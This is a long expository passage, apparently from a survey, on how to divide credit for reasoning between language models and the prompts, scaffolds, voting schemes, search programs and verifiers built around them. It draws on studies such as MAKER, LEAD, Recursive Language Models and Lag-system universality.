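Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, ran the first two tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and kept an instruction to reason step by step in every prompt. Deleting the examples usually left accuracy the same or improved it. In most settings, shuffling all the words in the examples or replacing half the words with "XXX" made little difference. Examples had seemed to help on GSM8K partly because the scoring program took the last number in each reply and missed correct answers written elsewhere. Anyone running these tests should therefore check whether a lower score reflects only a change in answer format.

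Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, improved with examples even after Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring. The same prompt can supply part of a procedure to one model and nothing useful to another, so researchers need to repeat the tests when the model changes. These newer studies also mostly use mathematics, which recent models have been trained on heavily, so they provide little evidence about how much a current model gains from a written procedure for an unfamiliar task.

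Giving the examples a consistent false rule is a sharper test than scrambling them. Suppose the examples are labelled "modulo 11" but always keep the remainder after division by 12. For (3+4)×5−9, a model that follows them will get 7, then 35−24=11, then 11−9=2, while a model that uses its own knowledge will still answer 4. An answer of 2 shows that the model followed the prompt, but a capable model may follow a bad example without needing one. Showing that the model needed the procedure also requires a low score without it. Codex's long addition meets both conditions, since its accuracy was 9.5% when the examples gave only answers and almost zero when every step in them contained an error.

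## Who divides the problem: people or the model

The people who taught Codex to add 19-digit numbers wrote the whole procedure into its prompt. A large part of any procedure is deciding which small questions to ask and in what order. The model could work out 3+4 in every run of the modulo-11 problem, but in the parser run it never had to identify 3+4 as the first step. When sub-questions go to the model in separate calls, we can see who wrote each one.

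### Examples of how to divide

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had the model divide the problem, but showed it how by starting the prompt for this step with a few examples of divided problems. A program then sent the model each sub-question, and finally the original problem, along with examples of solved sub-questions and the answers so far.

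One of their tasks is to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning" it goes like this:

1. The model divides the list into "think", then "think, machine", then "think, machine, learning".
2. It answers "k" for "think" and "ke" for "think, machine".
3. For the full list, it reads "ke" in the prompt, adds the "g" from "learning" and answers "keg".

The researchers compared this with chain-of-thought examples that used the same lists but worked out each one from scratch. They used OpenAI's code-davinci-002:

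| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

The division itself was always correct. Most of the remaining errors happened when the model dropped or doubled a letter while joining the pieces.

The gain was larger on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of actions. On commands that need long action sequences, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%. Both prompts contained the same 14 translated commands, which the researchers chose to cover everything a SCAN command can mean. The least-to-most system also had eight examples of how to break up a long command, so breaking up the commands accounts for the difference of more than 80 points.

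School arithmetic has no such fixed recipe, and the method barely helped there. With one worked example, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 60.9% to 62.4%. It rose by six points on problems with at least five steps and fell by two points on two-step problems.

Zhou and colleagues then wrote the decompositions themselves, and report that the model could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems once it had the correct one. This didn't surprise them, because when people break a maths problem into simpler ones they can solve, "we've essentially solved the original problem". On this view, whoever finds the right sub-questions has solved most of the problem, even if the model does all the arithmetic. The evidence is informal, though, because Zhou and colleagues don't say how many problems they tried, and a person who knows the solution can easily write sub-questions that give much of it away. They also found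 that example decompositions don't transfer well between kinds of problem. Examples from maths word problems don't show a model how to break down "Did Aristotle use a laptop?".

In decomposed prompting, people decide more in advance. Khot and colleagues write a separate prompt for each kind of sub-question, and another prompt, the decomposer, that shows how to combine them. Suppose the task is to join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan" with a space:

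1. The decomposer asks for the words in "Jack Ryan" and names the prompt that splits text, which returns "Jack" and "Ryan".
2. The decomposer asks for the first letter of each word. The controller program turns this into two calls, which return "J" and "R".
3. The decomposer asks the joining prompt to put them together, gets "J R" and ends the run.

Least-to-most prompting fixes the whole list of sub-questions at the start. In Khot and colleagues' method, the model writes each sub-question after seeing the earlier answers, so it can adapt. But people decide which kinds of sub-question are available, and they can change the division when the model does poorly. GPT-3 had trouble finding the third letter of a word, for example, so Khot and colleagues used one prompt to number the letters and another to pick one from the list. To reverse long lists, they had the system cut each list in half and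 apply the same procedure to each half until it reached lists of three, which the model could reverse reliably.

Developers seem to prefer to divide the task themselves. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 different prompts from Python programs on GitHub and used a language model to label the techniques in them. Instructions that spell out how to divide the task made up 10.34% of the labels, about 18 times the 0.56% for instructions that ask the model to work out the division.

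These percentages are shares of all the techniques found, not of prompts. Basmov and colleagues left out prompts for agents, which often have to plan for themselves. They also treated every prompt as a separate item, so they would miss cases where a program divides a problem by calling several prompts in turn. A developer can also leave the division to a capable model by just stating the task, and no label would record that.

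### A million moves, one at a time

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In 2025 this puzzle started a dispute about whether reasoning models really reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues had models write out every move. The models did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports that giving the models the solution strategy hardly helped. But Opus and Lawsen replied to Shojaee and colleagues that the same models could write a Python function that produces the entire solution.

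The two sides tested different things. Writing a correct program shows that a model has a method for the puzzle, though it may be remembering one because the puzzle is famous. If a model makes a mistake while listing hundreds of moves, it has failed to carry out a method, but it may still know one.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) built their experiment around this distinction without taking a side in the argument about thinking. They call finding a strategy "insight" and following it "execution". Most experiments mix the two, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed, so they put the strategy in every prompt and tested only execution.

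Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call for each move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a strategy of two sentences:

- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model, a small non-reasoning OpenAI model called gpt-4.1-mini, replies with the next move and the resulting position, and a program copies that position into the next prompt. People chose the strategy, the step size of one move, and the format of the position, which lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. If asked for a strategy, gpt-4.1-mini might well have suggested the same one, since it is the one models suggest most often.

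#### Why voting works

If the model gets each move right with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of getting s moves right in a row is pˢ. When p is 99.9%, the chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle is 0.999¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁵, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶.

MAKER instead samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. We can estimate how often the right answer is accepted by assuming the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to one other answer.

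If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes of its own. That particular sequence of votes has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The rival wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing one by the other gives the same ratio whatever w is, so it also holds for all the sequences together:

chance that the rival wins / chance that the right answer wins = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ.

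The two chances add up to 1, which gives

chance that one move is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

chance that all s moves are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ˢ.

With p at 99.9%, the results for 20 disks are:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
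| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely. With thirty disks, the puzzle takes more than a billion moves, but requiring a four-vote lead would again give a 99.9% chance of making no wrong moves.

Voting to correct the model's errors is affordable only because the designers limited each step to one move. If each call had to produce m moves, two replies would agree only if all m moves matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that this would multiply the cost of the whole task by about 1/pᵐ⁻¹, where p is the model's accuracy per move. With calls of 10,000 moves and the same accuracy per move, solving the puzzle would cost roughly 22,000 times as much.

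#### What happened in the run

With a required lead of three votes, MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. The "zero errors" in the paper's title describes the system, not the model. The model gave at least three replies per move and got about one in a thousand wrong, so the voting probably discarded a few thousand wrong replies.

The program also threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, such as a position that didn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The error rate climbed to about one in ten once a reply passed roughly 700 tokens.

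The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues published for this move, the model had read one peg's list from the wrong end and treated the bottom disk as the top one. If it had made that mistake more than half the time, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

The strategy in the prompt leaves exactly one correct move in every position, so the model did not have to plan. It only had to apply a two-sentence rule and update three lists, which a short program could also do. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test long execution, not find a new way to solve the puzzle. Their result is good evidence that voting can turn a model that is reliable at small steps into a system that is reliable over a million of them, but it is no evidence that gpt-4.1-mini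 can plan a million moves.

In a smaller experiment, the model also divided the problem, which was to multiply large numbers. One prompt asked it to split a problem into two simpler ones and say how to combine the results, and the system applied this prompt again to each part, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes at every stage, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication is a favourable case because school textbooks explain how to break it up.

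### When single steps are too small

MAKER's success might suggest that smaller steps are always safer, but in March 2026 Pushkin and Abbé described a puzzle where they aren't. In Checkers Jumping, n red pieces and n blue pieces stand in a row with an empty space between them. They have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the prompt contained a strategy and the model made one move per call. These are the success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini:

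| Method | 11 pieces per side (143 moves) | 12 pieces per side (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| One call per move, with a three-vote lead | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

With voting, a weaker model had completed a million moves of Hanoi, but in Checkers Jumping voting usually failed after fewer than 168 moves. The difference is in how errors are spread across steps. In Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was never above 8% at any step. In Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors at most steps, but with 12 or more pieces per side it was wrong more than half the time at a few of them. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes and one rival gets the rest, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of being the first to lead by three votes.

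Each call receives only the current position, so once that position is wrong, later calls start from the error and cannot correct it. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

Most errors came from miscopying the board rather than choosing the wrong move. O4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long row of identical red pieces, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one to a row of blue pieces. Each disk in Hanoi has its own number, which makes such slips less likely. Pushkin and Abbé think numbering the checkers might help, although they didn't test it. If they are right, part of the gap between the two puzzles comes from the notation people chose.

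Their own solution, LEAD, has the model look further ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model writes out the next eight moves, sometimes from the current position and sometimes from the one before. The program discards any continuation that conflicts with the moves already made, then counts the remaining proposals for the current move until one leads by three. With 12 pieces per side, LEAD used about 4.4 times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

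GPT-5.2's hardest step shows why the longer view helps. With 15 pieces per side, the model got this step right half the time when a call began there, and every time when the call began two moves earlier and continued through it. The model could make the move, but the problem had been divided in the wrong place.

The hard steps also differed between models, so people can't reuse one good set of breaks for every model. In another test, the model set the number of moves it would make before the program restarted it. Single moves usually worked better, but on the larger boards GPT-5.2 did better with its own breaks. Pushkin and Abbé attribute this to the breaks falling in varying places, which meant that GPT-5.2 often reached the hard steps from easier ones. This explanation doesn't require the model to identify the hard steps.

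### Letting the model write the division

In all these systems, people designed the division or gave examples of it for the task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave much more of the division to the model. Their scaffold stores a long input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's prompt. The prompt includes only the input's length, how it begins and how to access the rest. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, split it and save results. The code can also call a language model on any piece, even thousands of times in a loop. The model sees only a shortened version of what its code prints, and the run ends when the code stores a final answer.

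One of their tests, OOLONG-Pairs, asks for all the pairs of entries in a text that meet some condition. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones. GPT-5 scored as follows, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.1 |
| With code but no sub-calls | 43.9 |
| With code and sub-calls | 58.0 |
| With sub-calls that can make their own sub-calls, two levels deep | 65.5 |
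| The same, three levels deep | 76.0 |

The number of pairs is a likely reason for the model's failure. A thousand entries form 499,500 pairs, which a short loop can check but a model can't sensibly write out. Most of the improvement came with the code, before the model had any sub-calls. The length of the text can't be the cause, because its roughly 32,000 tokens fit easily into GPT-5's limit of 272,000.

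Sub-calls matter more when the task depends on what each entry means. The original OOLONG test involves classifying entries by meaning and combining the results. GPT-5 scored 44.0 by itself, 36.0 with code but no sub-calls, and 56.0 with code and sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues saw another model, Qwen3-Coder, use keyword rules instead when it couldn't make sub-calls.

The ability to run code isn't enough. OpenCode, a coding agent that also used GPT-5 and had the text in a file, scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, so the rest of the scaffold must have helped too. The model also has to be good at using the scaffold. Qwen3-Coder scored 23.1 with one level of sub-calls, and further levels lowered its score slightly because it often wrote code with syntax errors and its sub-calls did the same.

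Models can learn some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, work through unrelated tasks in the scaffold, then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 8B, on 1,000 of the better runs. Inside the scaffold, the trained version outperformed the original Qwen3 8B by a median of 28.3% across the four main tests and worked more than three times as fast. People still shaped the training data. The larger model often misused the commands for giving a final answer, confusing one with another in 16% of its turns, so the researchers wrote a program to correct common mistakes before training.

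### What recursion can do in principle

*Recursive Language Models* tests one scaffold. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study the general idea in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, using only two commands. "Call" opens a fresh context that contains only a sub-question. "Return" closes that context and passes only the answer back. The model can make further calls while working on a sub-question, and the contexts above it stay in storage.

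Their main theorem, for inputs of length n and any S(n) of at least n, is

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞).

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in time exponential in S(n). RM is the set of problems that a recursive model can solve when no single context is longer than about S(n). The two infinity signs mean that the theorem doesn't limit how deeply the calls are nested or how many tokens the model writes in total. Each context must hold the input and a number of extra tokens that grows only with the logarithm of the running time. For a trillion steps, that logarithm is about 40. A single chain of thought could need a context as long as the whole calculation.

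The proof divides the work of a Turing machine into questions about what the machine is doing at a given step and place, which the model can answer from the answers to questions about earlier steps. This can require an enormous depth of calls, and the model may have to answer the same question many times. The proof also starts from a machine that already solves the problem. It shows that every problem a computer can solve can be divided into small contexts, but it doesn't show how to find a practical division, which Zhou and colleagues considered most of the work.

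In a second paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues ask whether separate contexts also help a model learn. Their example is add(square(double(2)), 1), which keeps only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which leaves 6, and adding 1 gives 7. They trained models on records of such calculations. The recursive model's context contained only the current sub-question, while the chain-of-thought model's context contained everything written so far.

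The recursive model needed fewer examples to learn problems like those in training, but the chain-of-thought model matched it when given enough data. On calculations only modestly longer than those in training, the recursive model stayed accurate while the chain-of-thought model's accuracy collapsed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If an earlier value in the text matches the final answer throughout the training data, the model can learn to copy that value without learning the calculation. A recursive model can't learn this shortcut because the earlier value isn't in its context.

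This seems to conflict with LEAD, where isolating each step did harm. In both cases, the sub-question contains all the information a perfect solver needs. Isolation helped Yang and colleagues' model learn the right rule. But o4-mini already had the rule in its prompt and made mistakes applying it, which it had no chance to detect in isolated calls. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which separate contexts made answers depend more on the written steps but lowered accuracy.

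### What people still supply to a recursive model

In both of these theoretical papers, the training data already contained the division. For example, Yang and colleagues taught models logic puzzles and a small version of the board game Go by training them on records of recursive searches, so the models learned to carry out a division that the researchers had chosen. An exact solver produced the search records for Go.

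Zhang and colleagues let the model divide the problem, but they guide how it does so. In the prompt, they explain the Python session, strongly encourage sub-calls, suggest looking at the input first to decide how to divide it, and give examples of doing so. Such examples improved both the first attempt at a division and the final score, even when they came from an unrelated task. For Qwen3-Coder, the researchers had to add a sentence warning against too many sub-calls, because without it the model made thousands for basic tasks.

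They also measured what a person's advice on the division adds. LongCoT-mini is a set of hard problems made up of parts that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 tried them alone, then in the recursive scaffold, and then in the scaffold with hints about how to divide the problems:

| System | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 36.6% |
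| Recursive scaffold | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 93.0% |
| Recursive scaffold with hints | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% |

On chess, the model found a good division almost entirely by itself. On mathematics and computer science, its own divisions lowered its score well below what it got without the scaffold, and it needed the hints to exceed that score. Overall, the scaffold added 12 points without the hints, and the hints added another 15. So even with the same model and program, the person who wrote the hints deserves far more credit for the mathematics score than for the chess score.

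## What the surrounding program computes

When GPT-5.2 received hints on how to divide a problem, a program still had to run its code, store the sub-answers and pass them on. In the parser run of the modulo-11 problem, this bookkeeping took perhaps a few dozen machine operations. Other programs do much more, such as searching through alternatives, checking what the model writes or doing exact calculations. A few leave the model almost nothing to do except look things up.

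### Finding a route between six points

Suppose six points, A to F, have five one-way links: A→B, A→C, C→D, D→F and E→B. We want to know whether a path leads from A to F. The model has the links in its prompt, but it answers only whether there is a link from one given point to another.

A program does the rest with breadth-first search, which explores the points one link away from the start, then those two links away, and so on. It keeps a visited set of every point reached so far and a frontier of the points reached in the latest round. In each round, it queries the model about every possible link from the frontier to an unvisited point.

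| Round | Frontier | Unvisited points | Questions | Links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B, C, D, E, F | 5 | A→B, A→C |
| 2 | B, C | D, E, F | 6 | C→D |
| 3 | D | E, F | 2 | D→F |
| 4 | F | E | 1 | none |

The program finds nothing new in round 4, so it stops. F is in the visited set, so the answer is yes. The answers to the same 14 questions also show that A can't reach E.

The program skips questions about links back to visited points, so six points require at most 15 questions. For N points the limit is N(N − 1)/2. The visited set, the frontier and the next frontier each take one bit per point, so six points need 18 bits, plus a few counters. A thousand points could require 499,500 questions but only about 3,000 bits.

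The model performs nearly all the operations, because every answer takes at least one forward pass. But each answer is a lookup in a list of links and doesn't depend on any other answer, so a single line of code could replace the model without changing the result. The program selects all 14 questions, carries the results from one round to the next, determines when to stop and draws the conclusion.

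### Why a model may not be able to take over the search

In October 2026 Gai and colleagues used this problem to ask when a model can learn to do by itself what a scaffold did for it. Their theorem has two halves. In the first, they show that a question about a single link is easy for a circuit:

link(u, v) = OR, over all pairs (i, j), of [i→j exists AND u = i AND v = j].

For six points, the circuit makes 36 comparisons in parallel, and only the matching one can output 1. The circuit's depth doesn't depend on the number of points, and it needs no threshold gates. A breadth-first program that queries such a circuit decides reachability in polynomial time.

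The second half concerns a model that has to decide reachability itself. This problem is as hard as any in the class NL, which contains the problems a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. To find a route, such a computer guesses the next point, checks the link and discards the previous point. With a million points, it needs about 20 bits to store its position. Any such calculation can be drawn as a network with a point for each possible state and a link for each legal step, so a circuit that solved reachability could solve every problem in NL.

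If NL is not contained in TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can decide reachability in one pass for networks of every size. Letting the transformer write a logarithmic number of tokens doesn't change this.

Nobody has proved that NL is not contained in TC0, but this would follow from the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1, because NL contains NC1. Computational Complexity's *Why read proofs anymore?* (2026) reported that William Hoza posted a proof in November 2026 that NL = UL. That means the guessing computer never needs more than one successful series of guesses, but it doesn't tell us whether constant-depth circuits can solve the same problems without guessing.

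The theorem compares a program that may call the model thousands of times with a model that has to answer almost immediately. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a model can do the search alone if it writes a quadratic number of steps. The theorem also covers networks of unlimited size. For six points, a model could combine links into routes of up to two, then four, then eight links. These three rounds might well fit into one pass.

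The scaffold seems to give a large gain in power to the whole system, although Gai and colleagues describe the gain as the model's. The model answers the same easy question with or without the program, and the search would work equally well with any other way of looking up links.

### Training a model on the search logs

Gai and colleagues also tested whether small transformers could learn a scaffold's search from its written logs. They used two tasks:

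- In nested brackets, the model writes 64 brackets of four kinds, and each opening bracket needs a matching closing one in the right order.
- In Sokoban, a player on a 5×5 grid has to push a box onto a target past up to three walls. Solutions take 3 to 15 moves.

The first model, which had two layers and about 680,000 parameters, learned from correct solutions. The researchers put it inside a scaffold and logged what happened, including the mistakes and the steps the scaffold undid. They then trained a "student" of the same size to write such logs by itself.

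One scaffold, which they used for both tasks, takes back unpromising steps. Let V be the chance that the model will finish correctly from a given position. After each step, the program undoes the step with probability

max(ε, 1 − V after the step / V before the step),

where ε is a small minimum. If a move lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2, the program undoes it 75% of the time. In one version, the program estimates V by having the model finish the sequence many times and counting the successes.

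The other scaffold runs A* search on Sokoban. It keeps a queue of positions and always continues from the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and distance from the box to the target. From each position it tries only the two moves to which the model assigns the highest probability. It solved 99% of puzzles from the training distribution and 98% of a test set whose solutions were mostly longer.

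No student of the same size was as accurate as its scaffold on either task. Students that started from the original model ended up about as accurate as that model, and students trained from scratch on the logs were less accurate. Accuracy barely improved with twenty times as many logs, longer training, other log formats or a different mix of puzzles.

These results are good evidence that imitating a search is hard for a small model, but the theorem doesn't fully explain them. The puzzles have a fixed size, and the A* students wrote out the entire search before giving a plan, which took far more than a logarithmic number of steps. The students may have failed to learn a procedure that a model of their size could represent. The comparison with the backtracking scaffold looks somewhat unfair. When sampling to estimate V, the program used one trial run per estimate in the training logs but 1,000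 in the evaluation, so the student may have learned from a weaker search than the one it had to match.

The A* scaffold's 99% shouldn't be credited mainly to the model either, because ordinary A* search solves every solvable puzzle of this kind without a model. The model's suggestions made the logs about 36% shorter, but they probably also caused the few failures by leaving out a move that the solution needed.

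#### What narrows the gap

Three changes brought students closer to their scaffolds, and the six points show why each might help.

A larger model can do more in each pass, such as combining more links into longer routes. On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking scaffold. The gap to the A* scaffold shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew. Extra depth can't fully explain these gains, because the six smallest sizes all had two layers and differed mainly in width.

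Breadth-first search needs a visited set that grows with the network, but a simpler rule such as "go back one link if this point is a dead end" needs only the last few steps. Gai and colleagues tried a rule like this on brackets. When a checker found that the latest bracket was wrong, the program deleted the last four and the model wrote them again. The student learned to signal deletions itself, without a checker. On familiar sequences it reached 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for the original model without a scaffold and 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect checker, so there was little room for improvement. When the brackets appeared with different frequencies than in training, the student reached at most 68.0% and the scaffold 87.3%.

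A longer chain of thought spreads the search over more passes. A model that writes down the frontier and the visited set after each round only has to compute one round at a time. In the modulo-11 experiment with 20 operators, the transformer matched its scaffold once it had learned to write at least 19 of the 20 steps, which left at most one operation for the final answer. Accuracy dropped sharply at 18 steps, when the last pass had to cover two operations.

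#### Competition mathematics

The same researchers repeated the test on competition problems with Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model. The scaffold has the model write many independent solutions, then merge them in groups until one remains. In the largest version, the model writes 64 solutions and merges them four at a time into 16, then 4, then 1, for a total of 85 calls. The program stores the drafts and selects which ones the model sees together, but it doesn't check anything or do any mathematics.

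The model solved about 31% of the test problems in one attempt and 43.6% with 85 calls. Student models learned to write the attempts and the merged solution as one continuous text. Their scores levelled off at about 36%, achieving roughly two-fifths of the improvement, and were lower when they had to imitate trees with three levels of merging. Adjusting more of the model's weights during training raised the score by only 2.2 points. Moving to the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 closed the gap.

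This last result fits the idea that taking over a scaffold's job requires a larger model. But a 4-billion-parameter model also starts out better at mathematics, so it could reach the same score without learning much from the merging.

Sometimes the program's advantage is that it can hold more text than the model. Gai and colleagues also tried the merging scaffold on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write olympiad proofs. The scaffold gave no clear improvement with five to seven calls, but it did with 40. The full log of a 40-call run has about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once, so no student model could have imitated it in a single text.

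### Universal computers made of small lookups

A universal computer can run any program on any input, given enough time and memory. A language model that always picks the most likely token and reads a limited amount of text can't be one by itself, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that adding an external memory is enough to make it universal.

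He had Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, simulate a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. Each state has its own prompt, which contains an instruction and some worked examples. One step goes like this:

1. The machine is in state A and the current position on its tape contains 0. The program inserts the 0 into the prompt for state A.
2. The prompt gives a default result, "write 0, move right, go to state B", and another one to use if the symbol is 1. The model writes out the result that applies.
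3. The program picks out the three parts of the reply by matching text patterns, updates the tape and the position, and fetches the prompt for state B.

Two symbols and 15 states would give 30 cases, but one state does the same thing for either symbol, so there are 29. Schuurmans tested the model on all 29, and it was right every time. Because its output was deterministic, these checks cover a run of any length, and the system, unlike MAKER, doesn't need votes to correct random errors.

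Schuurmans kept the text matching simple so that the program couldn't be a universal computer on its own. But a table with 29 rows could replace the model and the system would still be universal, because a Turing machine is just a small table with an unlimited tape. The model contributes the ability to follow a written conditional. Some other models failed at this, and even this one couldn't reliably handle instructions with an "else".

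Almost two years later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini conceded in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) that the text-matching code had taken over some of the model's "computational responsibility". They removed that code by using a Lag system, a type of computer from the 1960s that works on a single string of symbols. At each step, it reads the first two symbols, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol to the end, ABC becomes BCA and then CAB, so the string acts as a rotating memory.

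With a single system prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system. A loop still has to append the output to the string, move forward by one symbol and prepend the system prompt again. This loop differs slightly from ordinary generation because the model reads from the start of the string instead of continuing from the latest text.

Removing the external memory made the system much slower. Moving one place to the right on the tape takes one call in the 2023 system, but about n³ calls in the Lag system for a string of n symbols, or nearly a billion for 1,000 symbols. This is impractical, and the researchers don't suggest using a model this way.

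#### What the result credits to the model

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt with which Llama 4 follows them all. They then tested untrained networks with random weights. They left these networks unchanged and trained two others, one to translate the symbols into inputs and one to translate the outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, the random networks also followed every rule.

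They conclude that training makes a language model more "programmable", meaning that people can more easily find a prompt that gets it to do what they want, but doesn't give the model its computing power. This seems right but incomplete, because the training of the two translating networks helped produce the correct answers. If an untrained network can pass the test, we can't infer from a pass what a trained model has learned.

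Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that when models fail at planning or logic, the cause can't be an inherent computational limit, only that no one has found the right prompt. But their proof allows unlimited calls and a string of unlimited length, so a model that answers in one pass, or in a few thousand tokens, may well run into a real limit. The same argument would also apply to a table of 1,857 rows that fails to plan a trip, because a suitable program could run on that table too.

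As in the six-point search, each call is a lookup whose result has meaning only because of the program around it. The string holds all the intermediate results, and people designed the universal machine and its rules. Whoever writes the starting string supplies the program the machine runs. The model deserves credit for following a couple of thousand short rules without a mistake, which is useful but is little evidence of whether it could have come up with any of them.

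### Exact tools and verifiers

A designer can also give part of the calculation to ordinary software. Suppose a model works through (3+4)×5−9 modulo 11 without a parser but sends each operation to a calculator. The model chooses the order of operations, carries the values forward and decides when to stop, while the calculator does all the arithmetic. In the parser run, the program handled the order, the values and the stopping point, and the model did the arithmetic. Both runs give 4, but only the calculator run is evidence that the model can work out the steps for evaluating an expression.

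It also matters who wrote the software. A breadth-first search for the six points may go through the same 14 lookups whether a designer supplies it or GPT-5 writes it in a Python session, but the method is the model's choice only if the model wrote the search.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes building planning systems around a verifier, which is software that tests whether an answer is correct. The model suggests a plan, and external critics check it. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the verifier also prompts the model to improve a plan that fails, and certifies the final one. The model can help in other ways, such as translating a plan into a form that the critics can read or helping experts describe the rules of a domain. But Kambhampati and colleagues don't credit the model with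 any ability to plan or verify.

They are right that the guarantee comes from the verifier. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong plan, however poor the suggestions are. But it can't guarantee that a right one will turn up. If each suggestion is correct with probability q, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one correct plan in n tries = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 5%, fifty tries succeed 92% of the time. With q at zero, no number of tries is enough.

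The size of q therefore measures the model's contribution, which can be large even when q is small. In Sokoban, with four possible moves at each step, there are about 1.07 billion sequences of 15 moves. A verifier can test one of them in only 15 steps, but if a puzzle has just a few solutions of that length, random suggestions would almost never pass. A model that is right one time in twenty has greatly narrowed the search.

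Kambhampati argues that such a model retrieves something like a remembered plan. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* extends this argument to models trained on plans, saying that the training merely turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. That may be true of familiar puzzles, but it is a much less convincing account of recent mathematics, where the verifier is often Lean, a program used to check every step of a formal proof, not to find the proof. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed that check and settled an open question. *Why read proofs anymore?* mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that is 17 million lines long, so readers have to rely on Lean to know that it is correct.

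How much credit a verifier deserves depends on the information built into it. Lean encodes the rules of logic, and a plan checker encodes which moves are legal, but the oracle in the modulo-11 experiment had the full solution. For Sokoban, Gai and colleagues built a perfect verifier that runs a breadth-first search after a move to check whether the puzzle is still solvable. When it approves a move, the search has found a way to finish the puzzle from there, so the system would avoid every dead end even if the model suggested moves at random.

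## How to separate the model's share from the scaffold's in an evaluation

With a perfect verifier, a Sokoban system's score would reveal little about its model. In their September 2026 audit of ComtradeBench, the benchmark of trade records, Zhang and colleagues allow for such cases by writing a score as

S(m, c, j),

where m is the model, c is the scaffold and j is the scorer that grades the result. Most leaderboards keep the scaffold and scorer the same, change the model, and present any difference in score as a difference between models.

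That reading is safe only if the model makes the decisions that the test is about:

decisions the test claims to measure ⊆ decisions left to the model.

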